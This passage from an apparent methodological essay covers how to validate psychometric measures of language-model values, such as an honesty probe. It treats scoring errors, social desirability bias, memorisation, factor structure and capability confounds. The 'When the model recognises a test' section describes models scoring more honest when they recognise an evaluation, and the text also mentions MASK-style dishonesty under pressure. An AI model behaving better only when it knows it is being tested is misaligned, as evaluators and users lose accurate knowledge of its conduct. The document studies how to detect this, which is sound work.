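Meyer and colleagues give two possible explanations for their results. Human questionnaires may be poor instruments for language models. An item such as "I like to go to parties" assumes a body and a social life, so a model's answer might depend on little more than the format, and a better instrument could still find stable traits. Alternatively, models may have no stable traits, apart from tendencies that developers trained into them, because their behaviour depends so heavily on context. The data fit both explanations, since a poor instrument and a lack of stable traits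 would each produce erratic answers.

For values, there is some evidence against the second reading. When Kovač and colleagues gave Mixtral no character to play, its ten values kept much the same order from one conversation to another. A uniform bias can't produce a stable order, because it raises every value equally. Something about the content of the portraits must have affected the answers, although it could have been how admirable each portrait sounded.

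### Mistakes with reverse-keyed items

Reverse-keyed items help only if the evaluator scores them correctly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested whether 37 models could stand in for people in a survey. Each model answered 68 questions about work while playing real Lithuanian employees, based on profiles with details such as age, education and position. They compared the answers with those of 263 employees and gave each model a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on features such as the distribution of answers and the correlations between items.

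Thirteen of the 68 items were reverse-keyed. In the first published version of the audit, the human answers to these items were already reversed, but the model answers were not. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, explain the error and its effects. On the item "I usually resist new ideas", people gave an average rating of 1.86, which becomes 4.14 after reversal. GPT-5.4 mini's average was 1.97, very close to the unreversed human average, but the analysis compared it with 4.14, so the model appeared badly wrong.

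Correcting the error raised the similarity scores of all 36 models, by a median of 0.093. GPT-5.4 mini's score rose less than most, so it fell from first place to tenth. MiniMax M3 moved from seventh to first. The main conclusion held, since the models still couldn't replace a human sample, but anyone who had used the original ranking to choose a model would have chosen the wrong one.

The original audit also used the wrong measure of a habit of agreeing. It subtracted the reverse mean from the forward mean, which in Meyer and colleagues' equation measures the trait and cancels the bias. The audit reported that GPT-5.4 mini agreed more than people did, by 1.29 human standard deviations. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the two means, using unreversed answers from both people and models, the gap between the model and people fell to 0.21.

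They recommend checking at least one item whose answer is known in advance. Checking "I usually resist new ideas" would have exposed the mismatch at once. An evaluator can also run invented answers through the scoring software. On the honesty probe, a respondent who gives 6 to every forward-keyed statement and 1 to every reverse-keyed one should score 6, and a respondent who gives 6 to everything should score 3.5. If the software fails to reverse the ratings for reverse-keyed statements, the first respondent scores 3.5 and the second scores 6.

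Even with correct scoring, a model can misread the items. The second audit included 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. One, Microsoft-Decision-1, gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 3.86 and answered most negated statements as if they were positive. Under the equation, this would count as bias. An evaluator can distinguish misreading from bias by comparing each mean with that of a human sample, because a habit of agreeing raises both means while misreading raises only the reverse mean. Microsoft-Decision-1's reverse mean was 6.2 human standard deviations above the human mean, and its forward mean was slightly below the human mean.

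The audits also show that response bias doesn't dominate every use of a model. When the models played employees with different profiles, forward- and reverse-keyed answers correlated negatively in all 31 models retested, as they do in people. This is compatible with the results for the 56 models, because a single model can give its characters clearly different attitudes even if its default persona differs from those of other models mainly in how it uses the scale.

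### Centring a forward-only questionnaire

The PVQ-40 has no reverse-keyed portraits, so an evaluator can't calculate a model's bias from it. But because it measures ten values, the evaluator can use the other nine to remove the bias from each one. Ignoring noise, a model's average rating for value v is:

rating for v = θᵥ + b

Its average over all the portraits is θ̄ + b, where θ̄ is the average strength of its values. Centring, the subtraction that Huang and colleagues used, gives:

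centred score for v = (θᵥ + b) – (θ̄ + b) = θᵥ – θ̄

Subtracting a model's average rating from each of its ratings removes any bias that shifts them all equally. Suppose a questionnaire measures three values on a six-point scale, and a model's true positions are 4.5 for benevolence, 4.0 for security and 2.0 for power. Their average is 3.5, so subtracting it gives centred scores of +1.0, +0.5 and –1.5. A bias of +1 raises the ratings to 5.5, 5.0 and 3.0 and their average to 4.5, which leaves the centred scores unchanged.

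Centring also removes θ̄, the overall strength of the values. It makes the scores depend on one another, much as counting wins does in forced choices. With ten values and the same number of portraits for each, the centred scores always add up to zero. Even if the ten values were unrelated and varied equally across models, their centred scores would have an average correlation of –0.11. A modest negative correlation between benevolence and power is therefore weak evidence that they conflict as Schwartz's theory predicts.

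Centring fails completely on a probe that measures only one construct. If all twelve statements in the honesty probe were forward-keyed, the model's average rating would be its honesty score, and subtracting the average would reduce that score to zero.

Centring also fails when the bias is not uniform, which can happen because the scale has a maximum. With a bias of +2, the model in the example would rate benevolence at 6.5, but the highest rating is 6. Its ratings become 6, 6 and 4, and the centred scores become +0.67, +0.67 and –1.33, so benevolence and security now look equally important.

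Some models also keep their ratings closer to the middle of the scale. In the second audit, people chose an end point in 27 per cent of their answers, while GPT-5.4 mini did so in 2.4 per cent. If a model halves every rating's distance from the midpoint, its centred scores are also halved, and its priorities among values appear weaker than they are.

An evaluator can test for such problems by asking every question twice, once with the scale running from low to high and once from high to low. If the centred profiles differ by more than repeated runs do, centring has not removed the effect of the format. Averaging the two versions cancels a preference for a position on the scale, but not a preference for the words "like me". An uncentred average of 5.6 out of 6 would suggest that many ratings have reached the ceiling. Meyer and colleagues suggest separating trait from bias by reversing the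 scale on half the items, which avoids rewriting the items, but they have not tested this.

A preference for portraits of admirable people could easily explain why the models in Huang and colleagues' study had such similar profiles. A uniform habit of choosing high or low numbers can't explain the similarity, because centring removes its effect.

### Answers that sound good

Psychologists call this preference social desirability bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Allen Edwards, who in the 1950s studied how the desirability of a trait affects whether people say they have it. Researchers often test people for the bias by giving them a list of flattering and unflattering statements, such as a claim to be always willing to admit a mistake, and counting the flattering answers. A person who claims every virtue on the list is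 probably exaggerating. This is harder to conclude about a language model, because developers train models to admit mistakes, so the flattering answer could be accurate.

Reverse-keyed items don't remove this bias. The desirable answers are to disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool". A model biased towards desirable answers therefore gives opposite answers to the two items, as a calm model would, and the equation counts the difference as trait.

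Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models Big Five questionnaires and varied the number of questions they saw. Once the models could infer that someone was testing their personality, their scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait, such as higher extraversion and lower neuroticism.

Meyer and colleagues found that the models in their study clustered near the middle of each trait, which seems to contradict this. One possible reason is that their main condition presented each item in a new conversation, with fewer clues that the item came from a personality test. Their analysis is also insensitive to a bias that all models share. If social desirability bias raised every model's agreeableness score by one point, the variance between models would stay the same.

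Measures of stated values are especially vulnerable to response bias because some values sound much better than others. According to Ye and colleagues, models avoid reporting less desirable values, such as hedonism, when researchers ask directly, but their answers to indirect questions set in a context reveal them. A profile with high benevolence and low power could therefore reflect either a model's priorities or a tendency to give the most admirable answer.

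A forced choice between equally attractive options can separate the two. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* describes a Big Five test with 30 pairs of statements about different traits. The researchers used an optimisation procedure to select pairs whose statements were similarly desirable, and respondents indicated how strongly they preferred one to the other. The researchers tested nine models playing characters with known personality profiles. On ordinary rating scales, all nine strongly favoured desirable answers. The matched pairs greatly reduced this bias and still recovered the intended profiles fairly well.

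That result supports the method for assigned personalities, but it doesn't establish that the method finds the values of a default assistant. Matching is also imperfect because a model's training may have favoured one of two statements that people find equally appealing. An evaluator should therefore ask models as well as people to rate how desirable each statement sounds.

For the honesty probe, an evaluator could pair "Writers deserve to know what is wrong with their work" with an equally appealing statement about protecting a beginner's confidence. If the model that scored 4.8 on the ratings chooses honesty in only 51 per cent of many such pairs, its high score probably came from how good the honest statements sounded. The evaluator should not then report a preference for honesty over kindness.

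Evaluators can also ask the model to make the best possible impression and compare those answers with its ordinary ones. If the score rises from, say, 4.8 to 5.7, the ordinary answers were at least not as flattering as the model could make them. If it stays at 4.8, the evaluator can't tell whether the model was already trying to look good or whether its real answers happen to be admirable.

Telling a model not to worry about how its answers look is less dependable. In the first audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instructed the models to use the full scale and not to adjust their answers for social desirability, because several had chosen the midpoint too often in pilot runs. The models' answers still varied much less than people's. The standard deviation across a respondent's answers averaged 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people.

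### Memorised questionnaires

Psychologists have published many questionnaires with their scoring rules, so a model may have seen both in training. It could then repeat typical human answers, or work out which trait an item measures and give the answer that usually goes with that trait. Either would make its answers more coherent than they would be on unfamiliar items. Meyer and colleagues found less bias on the personality questionnaire than on the risk instruments, with averages of 0.30 and 0.51 on their index. They suggest the training data may contain more information about personality tests. If so, part of the models' better performance on personality comes from familiarity with the tests.

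The simplest check is to ask the model to recite the questionnaire. In the first audit, the researchers gave each model an item's number and asked for the text, or showed it one item and asked for the next. They counted a reply as substantially verbatim if its edit distance from the published item was at most 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Edit distance is based on how many characters would have to change to turn one text into the other.

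Verbatim recall was rare. The highest rate was 4.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.5 397B, and 22 of the 37 models recalled nothing. Many models responded that they did not know the item, while others generated a plausible but invented one. A model's rate of recall was unrelated to how closely its survey answers resembled people's, with a rank correlation of –0.04.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that memorised wording does not explain the similarity scores. This is convincing for their questionnaires, which were Lithuanian translations, though the correlation adds little because most models were tied at zero. It is less reassuring for the PVQ-40 or an English Big Five test, which may be discussed far more in the training data. One model, GLM 5.1, couldn't produce the Lithuanian items but wrote out English ones while reasoning about the question. The researchers acknowledge that models may have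 learned from paraphrases or the English originals. A model could also recognise an item that it can't recite.

New items provide a better test. Suppose the twelve statements of the honesty probe have been online for two years. The evaluator writes twelve more about the same six situations, with the same keying, and keeps them private. If a model scores 4.8 on the old set and 3.9 on the new one, it may have memorised the old statements, or the new ones may be harder to agree with. To check, the evaluator can give both sets to a group of people or to an older model trained before the first set appeared. If the comparison group or older model scores the same on both, memorisation becomes the likelier explanation for the gap. If the tested model instead scores about 4.8 on both sets, its score did not depend on the published wording, though it may still have learned in general how people answer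 such questions.

Translating the items is less informative. In the first audit, switching the questionnaire between Lithuanian and English changed an item's average rating by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between repeated runs. That shift may have nothing to do with memory. Ye and colleagues warn that differences between languages can come from the model, the translation or the culture the model associates with the language.

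### When the model recognises a test

A model can recognise a test without changing its answers, so evaluators have to measure recognition and its effect separately. The study by Salecha and colleagues provides evidence of both. But a model given a longer list of questions also has more of its own answers to stay consistent with, which could contribute to the shift in answers they found. Because the study dates from 2024 and covers personality, evaluators can't use it to estimate how often a current model recognises a test of honesty or how much recognition changes its score.

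To measure how well a model recognises a test, the evaluator can mix prompts from the probe with real requests from users, show the model each one in a separate conversation, and ask whether it comes from a test. The real requests are needed for comparison. A model that labels 95 per cent of the probe's prompts as tests recognises them well if it labels only 10 per cent of real requests that way, but if it labels 90 per cent of them that way, it takes nearly everything for a test. The answers are not conclusive, because the question itself may make the model suspect a test when it otherwise would not have. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test avoids this problem, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

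Measuring how test awareness affects the honesty score requires an experiment. Comparing prompts that the model recognised as tests with those it did not is unreliable, because artificial prompts may be easier to recognise and may also change the answers for other reasons. The evaluator should keep each honesty statement the same and change the questions before it. The statement follows eleven other questions about honesty in one version and eleven questions about unrelated subjects in the other. The evaluator writes the answers to these questions in advance and uses the same ratings in both versions, so that the model has the same pattern of numbers to imitate. If the honesty score is 4.8 in the first version and 3.6 in the second, and rewording alone doesn't produce such a gap, the score depends on how obvious the purpose of the test is.

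Evaluators can make a test's purpose less obvious by leaving out the names of constructs and subscales, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did in their survey prompts. This can't hide the purpose completely, because a series of statements with a rating scale doesn't look much like an ordinary request. If the model recognises the test, that matters less for a claim about what it endorses when asked than for a claim about how it behaves.

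Suppose the company with the manuscript service gives a model 100 weak manuscripts, tells it that each is part of an honesty evaluation, and finds that it names the main fault in 83. The company then sends the same manuscripts through its normal interface, with messages written like those of its users, and the model names the main fault in only 55. The second figure is the better estimate of what writers will experience, provided the model did not recognise those requests as a test too.

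## Comparing the score with related and unrelated measures

A probe can pass all of these checks and still measure something other than honesty. An evaluator therefore also needs to know whether the probe's score correlates with other measures of honesty, and whether it correlates more strongly with them than with measures of kindness or general ability. Within a probe, items written for the same value should also correlate more strongly than items written for different values.

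### Structure inside a probe

Researchers study this structure with factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many items by a few unobserved variables called factors. An item's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are related. If there is only one factor, and the items and factor are standardised, the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings.

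Suppose three statements in the honesty probe have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor. The factor then predicts correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 between them. If the second and third statements actually correlate at 0.75, they must share something besides that factor, perhaps because both are about gifts. In exploratory factor analysis, software estimates all the loadings from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide beforehand which items belong to which factor, then measure how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations.

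Naming the factor requires interpretation. For example, if the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements load on one factor in the same direction, that factor is response bias, not honesty.

Schwartz's theory predicts that his ten values form a circle. Researchers look for it with multidimensional scaling, which places the values on a flat map so that values with high correlations lie close together. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, compared such maps for six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1, with a map based on data from 53,472 people. The study used a revised questionnaire with 57 portraits, which divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones. Each model answered it 300 times under each of five prompts, at two temperatures.

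The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire. The other prompts told the model to answer as a particular person. In the version that Rozen and colleagues call a value anchor, that person cares about one thing, such as obeying all rules and laws. The table shows how far the models' maps were from the human map, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Prompt | Distance from the human map, lowest to highest |
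|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A character the model had invented | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10–0.23 |

The anchor worked because it affected more than one value. A model told to care about one value also gave high ratings to neighbouring values on the circle and low ratings to opposite values. Since the anchor changed from run to run, the ratings of neighbouring values rose and fell together.

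This is good evidence that the models have learned how people's values relate to each other, since the prompt described one value and the models supplied the other eighteen. The prompt also contained all 57 portraits, so the models' earlier answers could guide later ones. But the default assistant isn't given a value to start from, so the result doesn't show what its priorities are.

Rozen and colleagues conclude from the results under the basic prompt that models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities, but the maps alone don't support this. The 300 runs of one model under one prompt differed only in sampling noise and in whether the portraits described men or women, so the correlations across those runs mostly reflect noise. A model that gave identical ratings every time would have stable priorities but no correlations to map. Better evidence is that models under the basic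 prompt sometimes gave conflicting answers to portraits of the same value.

### Whether the items work alike in people and models

Comparing a model with people requires measurement invariance. Two respondents with the same level of a trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A simple equation for one item shows what can go wrong:

rating = intercept + loading × trait + error

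Suppose a person and a model both have a trait level of 4 for honesty, and a statement has a loading of 1 for both people and models. If its intercept is 0 for people but 0.8 for models, because developers trained the models to endorse candour, the person's average rating will be 4.0 and the model's 4.8. The model will look more honest even though both have the same trait level.

Researchers test for invariance in steps. They first check that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups. If the loadings are also equal, a one-point difference in the trait has the same effect on ratings in each group. They can compare the groups' average scores only if the intercepts are equal too. A stricter test also requires equal error variances.

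Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, stopped at the first step. They gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with each model playing 100 characters. When people take the questionnaire, the items form five clear groups, one for each trait. None of the models reproduced these groups, whether the items were asked in one conversation or separately. Because the human grouping did not fit the models' answers, testing whether the loadings and intercepts were equal for people and models made no sense.

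The next table shows their results for the shared conversation. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how well a proposed arrangement of items reproduces the data, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three factors per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
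| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst fit for the five traits together. A high alpha can't show that the items of a scale share one factor, because that is an assumption of the measure. An evaluator who looked only at alpha would have judged Llama 2 a better respondent than people.

The human answers don't fit well either, and the human figure for all five traits comes from a different questionnaire. But dividing each trait into three facets brought the fit for people close to the standard, while it made the fit for GPT-4 worse. Adding a factor for the habit of agreeing improved the fit for people further, but with that factor the software could not find a solution for any model.

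Two features of the study may exaggerate the failure. A hundred respondents is a small sample for 60 items, which tends to lower the fit index. The characters' descriptions, such as "I am a vegan" and "I have a marketing job", also reveal little about personality, and five traits can't appear in the data if the characters hardly differ on them. The models date from 2023, so the study can't rule out invariance in current ones, but anyone who compares a current model's score with human norms still has to establish invariance.

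### One component across 45 questionnaires

If models' answers don't follow the human traits, they may follow some other pattern. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires about personality, values, emotions, thinking style and well-being, without assigning them a character to play. They calculated each model's score on each questionnaire, then applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance.

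This first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in the 45 scores. If the scores were unrelated, the first component across 50 models would account for about 8 per cent by chance. Thirty-two of the questionnaires, including tests of empathy, mindfulness and the need for definite answers, had correlations with the component above 0.5 or below -0.5.

Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 of the items to help identify what the component was. Models at one end tended to agree more with statements about inner experience, such as emotions and bodily sensations, while those at the other end tended to agree more with socially desirable statements. Each of these two properties predicted an item's relation to the component when the other was held constant, but all six rated properties together explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences between items.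 Plisiecki and colleagues stress that a model's agreement with a statement about dizziness or grief does not establish that it experiences either.

The scoring method made a large shared component more likely. The researchers weighted each questionnaire's items by the main way models' answers differed, instead of using the published scoring key. If models differ mainly in a general habit of responding, that habit will dominate all such scores. Published keys, with their reverse-keyed items, might produce scores that overlap less.

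Even if the shared component were smaller, agreement with another questionnaire would be weak evidence that the honesty probe measures honesty. For example, a correlation of 0.6 with a humility scale might reflect only how readily models give admirable answers.

### A few dozen related models

These correlations treat each model as one respondent, and there are few models to test. Even with 25 models, an evaluator can't distinguish a correlation of 0.30 from zero. Factor analysis needs many such correlations at once, 171 for 19 values, and chance will make some of them large.

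Models are also related to one another. Several may come from one developer, share training data or descend from the same base model, so a second version of a model adds less information than an unrelated one would. *GYROval* cites a formula from survey research that gives a rough idea of the loss for an average score:

effective sample = number of models / (1 + ρ × (models per developer – 1))

Here ρ is the correlation between models from the same developer. With 50 models, five from each of ten developers, and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample is 50/3, or about 17. According to the benchmark's review of earlier statistical work, a test that should give false positives 5 per cent of the time gives them 8 to 12 per cent of the time with panels of 11 to 20 models.

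The size of ρ depends on the property, and models from the same developer aren't always similar. On Plisiecki and colleagues' component, where scores ran from about –10 to 8, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored –10.34. An evaluator should estimate the similarity from the data rather than assume it.

It is also unclear what population the models represent. A psychologist can sample from a defined population, such as Lithuanian employees, but an evaluator mostly tests whatever models are available and affordable. Adding ten small, old models that answer erratically can create a correlation between two measures, since those models may score low on both.

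### Personas as respondents

Researchers can avoid the shortage by having one model play as many characters as they need, often hundreds. These characters can differ much more than default assistants do. But the correlations then describe how that model portrays different people, and they may not hold between models. For example, forward- and reverse-keyed answers correlated negatively across the characters one model played but positively across default models.

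Researchers can also produce varied respondents without personas. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four older models a survey about product recommendations on Amazon. They supplied a random answer to a randomly chosen first question, then let the model answer the rest with the earlier answers in view. They report that the responses generally met the standards for validity, except that LLaMA-2's answers to related items did not agree closely enough.

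With this method, the differences between respondents come from the first answer. A model that is shown a favourable answer about recommendations will probably give favourable answers to later questions too. The resulting correlations show that the model can continue a pattern, which is useful for simulating customers, but they are not evidence of the model's own attitude to shopping.

### The case for valid personality scores

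*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) provides the most extensive evidence in favour of questionnaires. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The questionnaires come from different research traditions, so agreement between them is more informative than agreement between two halves of one test.

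The researchers had each model answer as 1,250 simulated respondents, created by combining 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. They presented each item separately and recorded the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Including 11 further tests of related characteristics, each model gave 523,750 responses.

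In base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, the two measures of the same trait were almost unrelated. They agreed much more closely in instruction-tuned models, and most closely in the larger ones.

| Model | Average correlation between two measures of the same trait | Average margin over correlations between different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | –0.02 |
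| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Scores from the larger tuned models also correlated with other measures in many of the ways that psychologists find in people. Higher agreeableness went with lower aggression, and higher neuroticism with more negative emotions. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with the value of achievement and 0.73 with conformity. When the researchers described a character with adjectives such as "silent" or "talkative", at nine levels of intensity, the scores followed the requested level closely in eleven of twelve models.

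This is strong evidence that a capable model can portray a personality consistently across two questionnaires. Base models received the same prompts and failed, so the prompts alone can't explain the consistency. An evaluator who wants to simulate varied survey respondents has good reason to prefer a large instruction-tuned model.

The evidence doesn't extend to the personality of a default assistant. All the variation came from biographies and wordings that the researchers supplied, and they limit their claim to some models under specific prompts. A model could pass every test because it has learned that disagreeable people are described as aggressive. The effective sample is also smaller than 1,250, since the respondents share 50 biographies.

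Both measures are also rating scales on which the respondent describes itself, and the researchers used the same 25 combinations of wording for both. If one wording leads a model to give more flattering answers, it can raise the agreeableness score on both questionnaires, and so raise the correlation between them. The last column of the table suggests that different traits do overlap. GPT-4o's margin of 0.48 implies that measures of different traits had an average absolute correlation of about 0.42, compared with about 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

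Sühr and colleagues tested something different, which may be why their results appear to contradict these. Serapio-García and colleagues correlated total scores, in which much of the response bias cancels out and errors on single items average away. Sühr and colleagues examined whether individual items formed the expected groups. Totals can agree across questionnaires even when many items don't fall into those groups. Sühr and colleagues also suggest that the 300-item questionnaire may suit models better, or that PaLM may simulate people better than the models they tested.

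### Traits and methods

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a way to separate a trait from the method used to measure it. The matrix contains the correlations between at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Suppose an evaluator measures how much models value honesty and kindness, first with a forward-keyed questionnaire and then with dilemmas. Each dilemma sets one of the two values against convenience, so choosing honesty never automatically means choosing against kindness. Illustrative results follow, with reliabilities in brackets.

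| | Honesty, questionnaire | Kindness, questionnaire | Honesty, dilemmas | Kindness, dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, questionnaire | (0.95) | | | |
| Kindness, questionnaire | 0.70 | (0.95) | | |
| Honesty, dilemmas | 0.25 | 0.02 | (0.70) | |
| Kindness, dilemmas | –0.02 | 0.25 | 0.45 | (0.70) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study that applies the matrix to ratings of physical strain, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The reliabilities should be the highest figures in the matrix, as they are here. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially, and more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method. The honesty correlation of 0.25 passes this comparison because it is well above 0.02 and –0.02, but about 62 independent models would be needed to distinguish it from zero.

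The same-trait correlation should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by one method. Here it is much lower. The two measures of honesty correlate only 0.25, while honesty and kindness correlate 0.70 when both come from the questionnaire. A model's kindness rating therefore predicts its honesty rating far better than its handling of dilemmas about honesty does.

Honest models might really be kinder, which would raise the 0.70 correlation between honesty and kindness measured by the same method. The near-zero correlations between different values measured by different methods are evidence against this. If the two values had a true correlation of 0.7, and each value correlated at 0.25 across methods, honesty measured by questionnaire and kindness measured by dilemma should correlate at about 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.18.

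If the traits are unrelated and both methods reflect them equally well, the matrix implies that the shared trait accounts for 25 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores, the method for 70 per cent and random error for 5 per cent. Even perfectly reliable measurement would raise the correlation of 0.25 between the two methods only to 0.25/√(0.95 × 0.70), or 0.31.

An evaluator who still suspects that the honesty score contains something useful can test whether it adds information to the kindness score. If the two questionnaire scores together predict honest choices no better than the kindness score alone, the separate label "honesty" has no support. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026), which measures attitudes to pensions, uses tests of this kind on overlapping constructs.

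Published matrices vary in how different their methods are. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* includes one that correlates its new questionnaire with the 44-item Big Five questionnaire. Both use self-ratings, so high correlations could come from the shared method. The measures failed a harder test in the same study, which compared direct statements with scenarios.

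Results are much better for assigned characters. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) measured six characteristics by several methods, including open-ended answers scored by a model judge. It used 75 personas for each combination of model and way of constructing the persona. On one dataset, the average correlation between methods for the same trait was 0.73, and 68 per cent of 360 comparisons met all three criteria that concern correlations between measures.

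Tests on two further datasets confirmed that respectfulness and emotional volatility were easy to distinguish from other traits, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity often were not. An overall pass rate would hide these differences, so evaluators should report the result for each trait they name. As with Serapio-García and colleagues, the high correlations show that models can maintain an assigned character, but they are not evidence that default assistants differ in these traits.

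### Short answers and long answers

Most users ask a model for advice and receive several paragraphs. They never ask it to rate a statement, so evaluators need to know whether values measured by short answers also appear in long ones. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) compared short and long answers from five models with seven to nine billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They varied the number of arguments in the long answers because some users want more detail than others.

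Value preferences in short answers correlated only weakly with those in long responses. But preferences in long responses also correlated weakly with one another when the number of arguments differed, so the first result doesn't prove that the short answers are wrong and the long ones right. If a model's apparent values change when it gives five arguments instead of two, one long format is a poor standard for judging other measures. Additional training to align the models with human preferences improved consistency only modestly.

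Other comparisons give similar results. *GYROval* describes an earlier benchmark, STONIC, which ranked each model's values using both the PVQ-40 and free-text completions. The median correlation between a model's two rankings was 0.04. That figure comes from 14 cases, and STONIC tested only open-weight models. Ye and colleagues' review also notes that the values models express in questionnaires often differ from those they express in open-ended conversations.

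These findings mainly concern small or open models, so a leading commercial model might be more consistent. Until someone shows that one is, an evaluator should name the format along with the value.

### Capability as a common cause

Two different methods can also agree because both measure general capability. A more capable model may be better both at recognising the approved answer on a questionnaire and at finding the considerate option in a dilemma. It will then score high on both, and the agreement will look like evidence that it holds a value.

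Ren and colleagues raised this problem for safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used a principal component to summarise each model's results on ordinary capability tests, then compared that summary with the model's scores on safety tests. Many of the safety scores were closely correlated with capability, so a developer could present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety.

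An evaluator can estimate how much of a correlation capability explains by calculating a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ – r₁c × r₂c) / √((1 – r₁c²) × (1 – r₂c²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two measures, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with capability. Suppose the honesty probe correlates 0.60 with a benchmark of truthful answers, and the probe and the benchmark correlate 0.70 and 0.80 with capability. The partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.56)/√(0.51 × 0.36), or about 0.09, so the two measures of honesty would be almost uncorrelated among equally capable models.

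This adjustment can also remove too much. Being truthful requires knowing the truth, so some of the relation between capability and a truthfulness score is part of what that benchmark measures. Whether to adjust for capability therefore depends on how the construct is defined. The honesty probe's definition excludes ignorance, so a model should not look more honest merely because it knows more.

The MASK benchmark (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something false. It compares the model's statement under pressure with its earlier answers as well as with the facts. A model that consistently names Sydney as the capital of Australia is inaccurate but not dishonest. A model fails the honesty test if it names Canberra when asked neutrally but Sydney when a user would prefer that answer.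 Studies that score only whether the final answer is true can't distinguish these cases. In the original results, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) combines two statistical approaches to analysing benchmark scores. Ordinary factor analysis does not account for model size, so the main factor it finds can be little more than a proxy for the number of parameters. Methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, do not account for measurement error and fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, a language model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn influence its benchmark scores, with some error in each score.

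Kearns fitted the model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of language models. The dominant factor that had been a proxy for model size disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than the scaling-law method did. The approach suits open models best because it requires each model's size, which many companies keep secret. Kearns studied reasoning and language tasks, so it is still unknown whether the method works for values.

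For closed models, an evaluator can add a capability test to the matrix of traits and methods. If the honesty probe correlates more strongly with mathematics scores than with honest choices in dilemmas, it is a better guide to a model's mathematical ability than to how candid the model will be with users.

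## Testing whether stated values predict behaviour

The company with the manuscript service needs a model that tells writers when a book is weak, rather than one whose questionnaires agree with one another. To test whether a probe predicts this, an evaluator needs a criterion, which is an outcome outside the probe that the probe's score should predict. For the honesty probe, the criterion could be the share of weak manuscripts for which the model tells the writer the main fault.

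### Choosing a criterion

The criterion has to match the construct. The honesty probe's definition excludes ignorance, so failing to notice a plot hole doesn't count as putting the writer's feelings first. To check whether the model noticed the fault, the evaluator can send each manuscript in two separate conversations, once as a publisher who wants a list of faults and once as the hopeful author. The evaluator then counts only the manuscripts whose main fault the model reports to the publisher. If the model leaves that fault out of its reply to the author, ignorance can't be the reason.

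Someone also has to score the replies independently of the probe. Human coders should not know the models' probe scores, and the same model judge should not score both the probe and the feedback.

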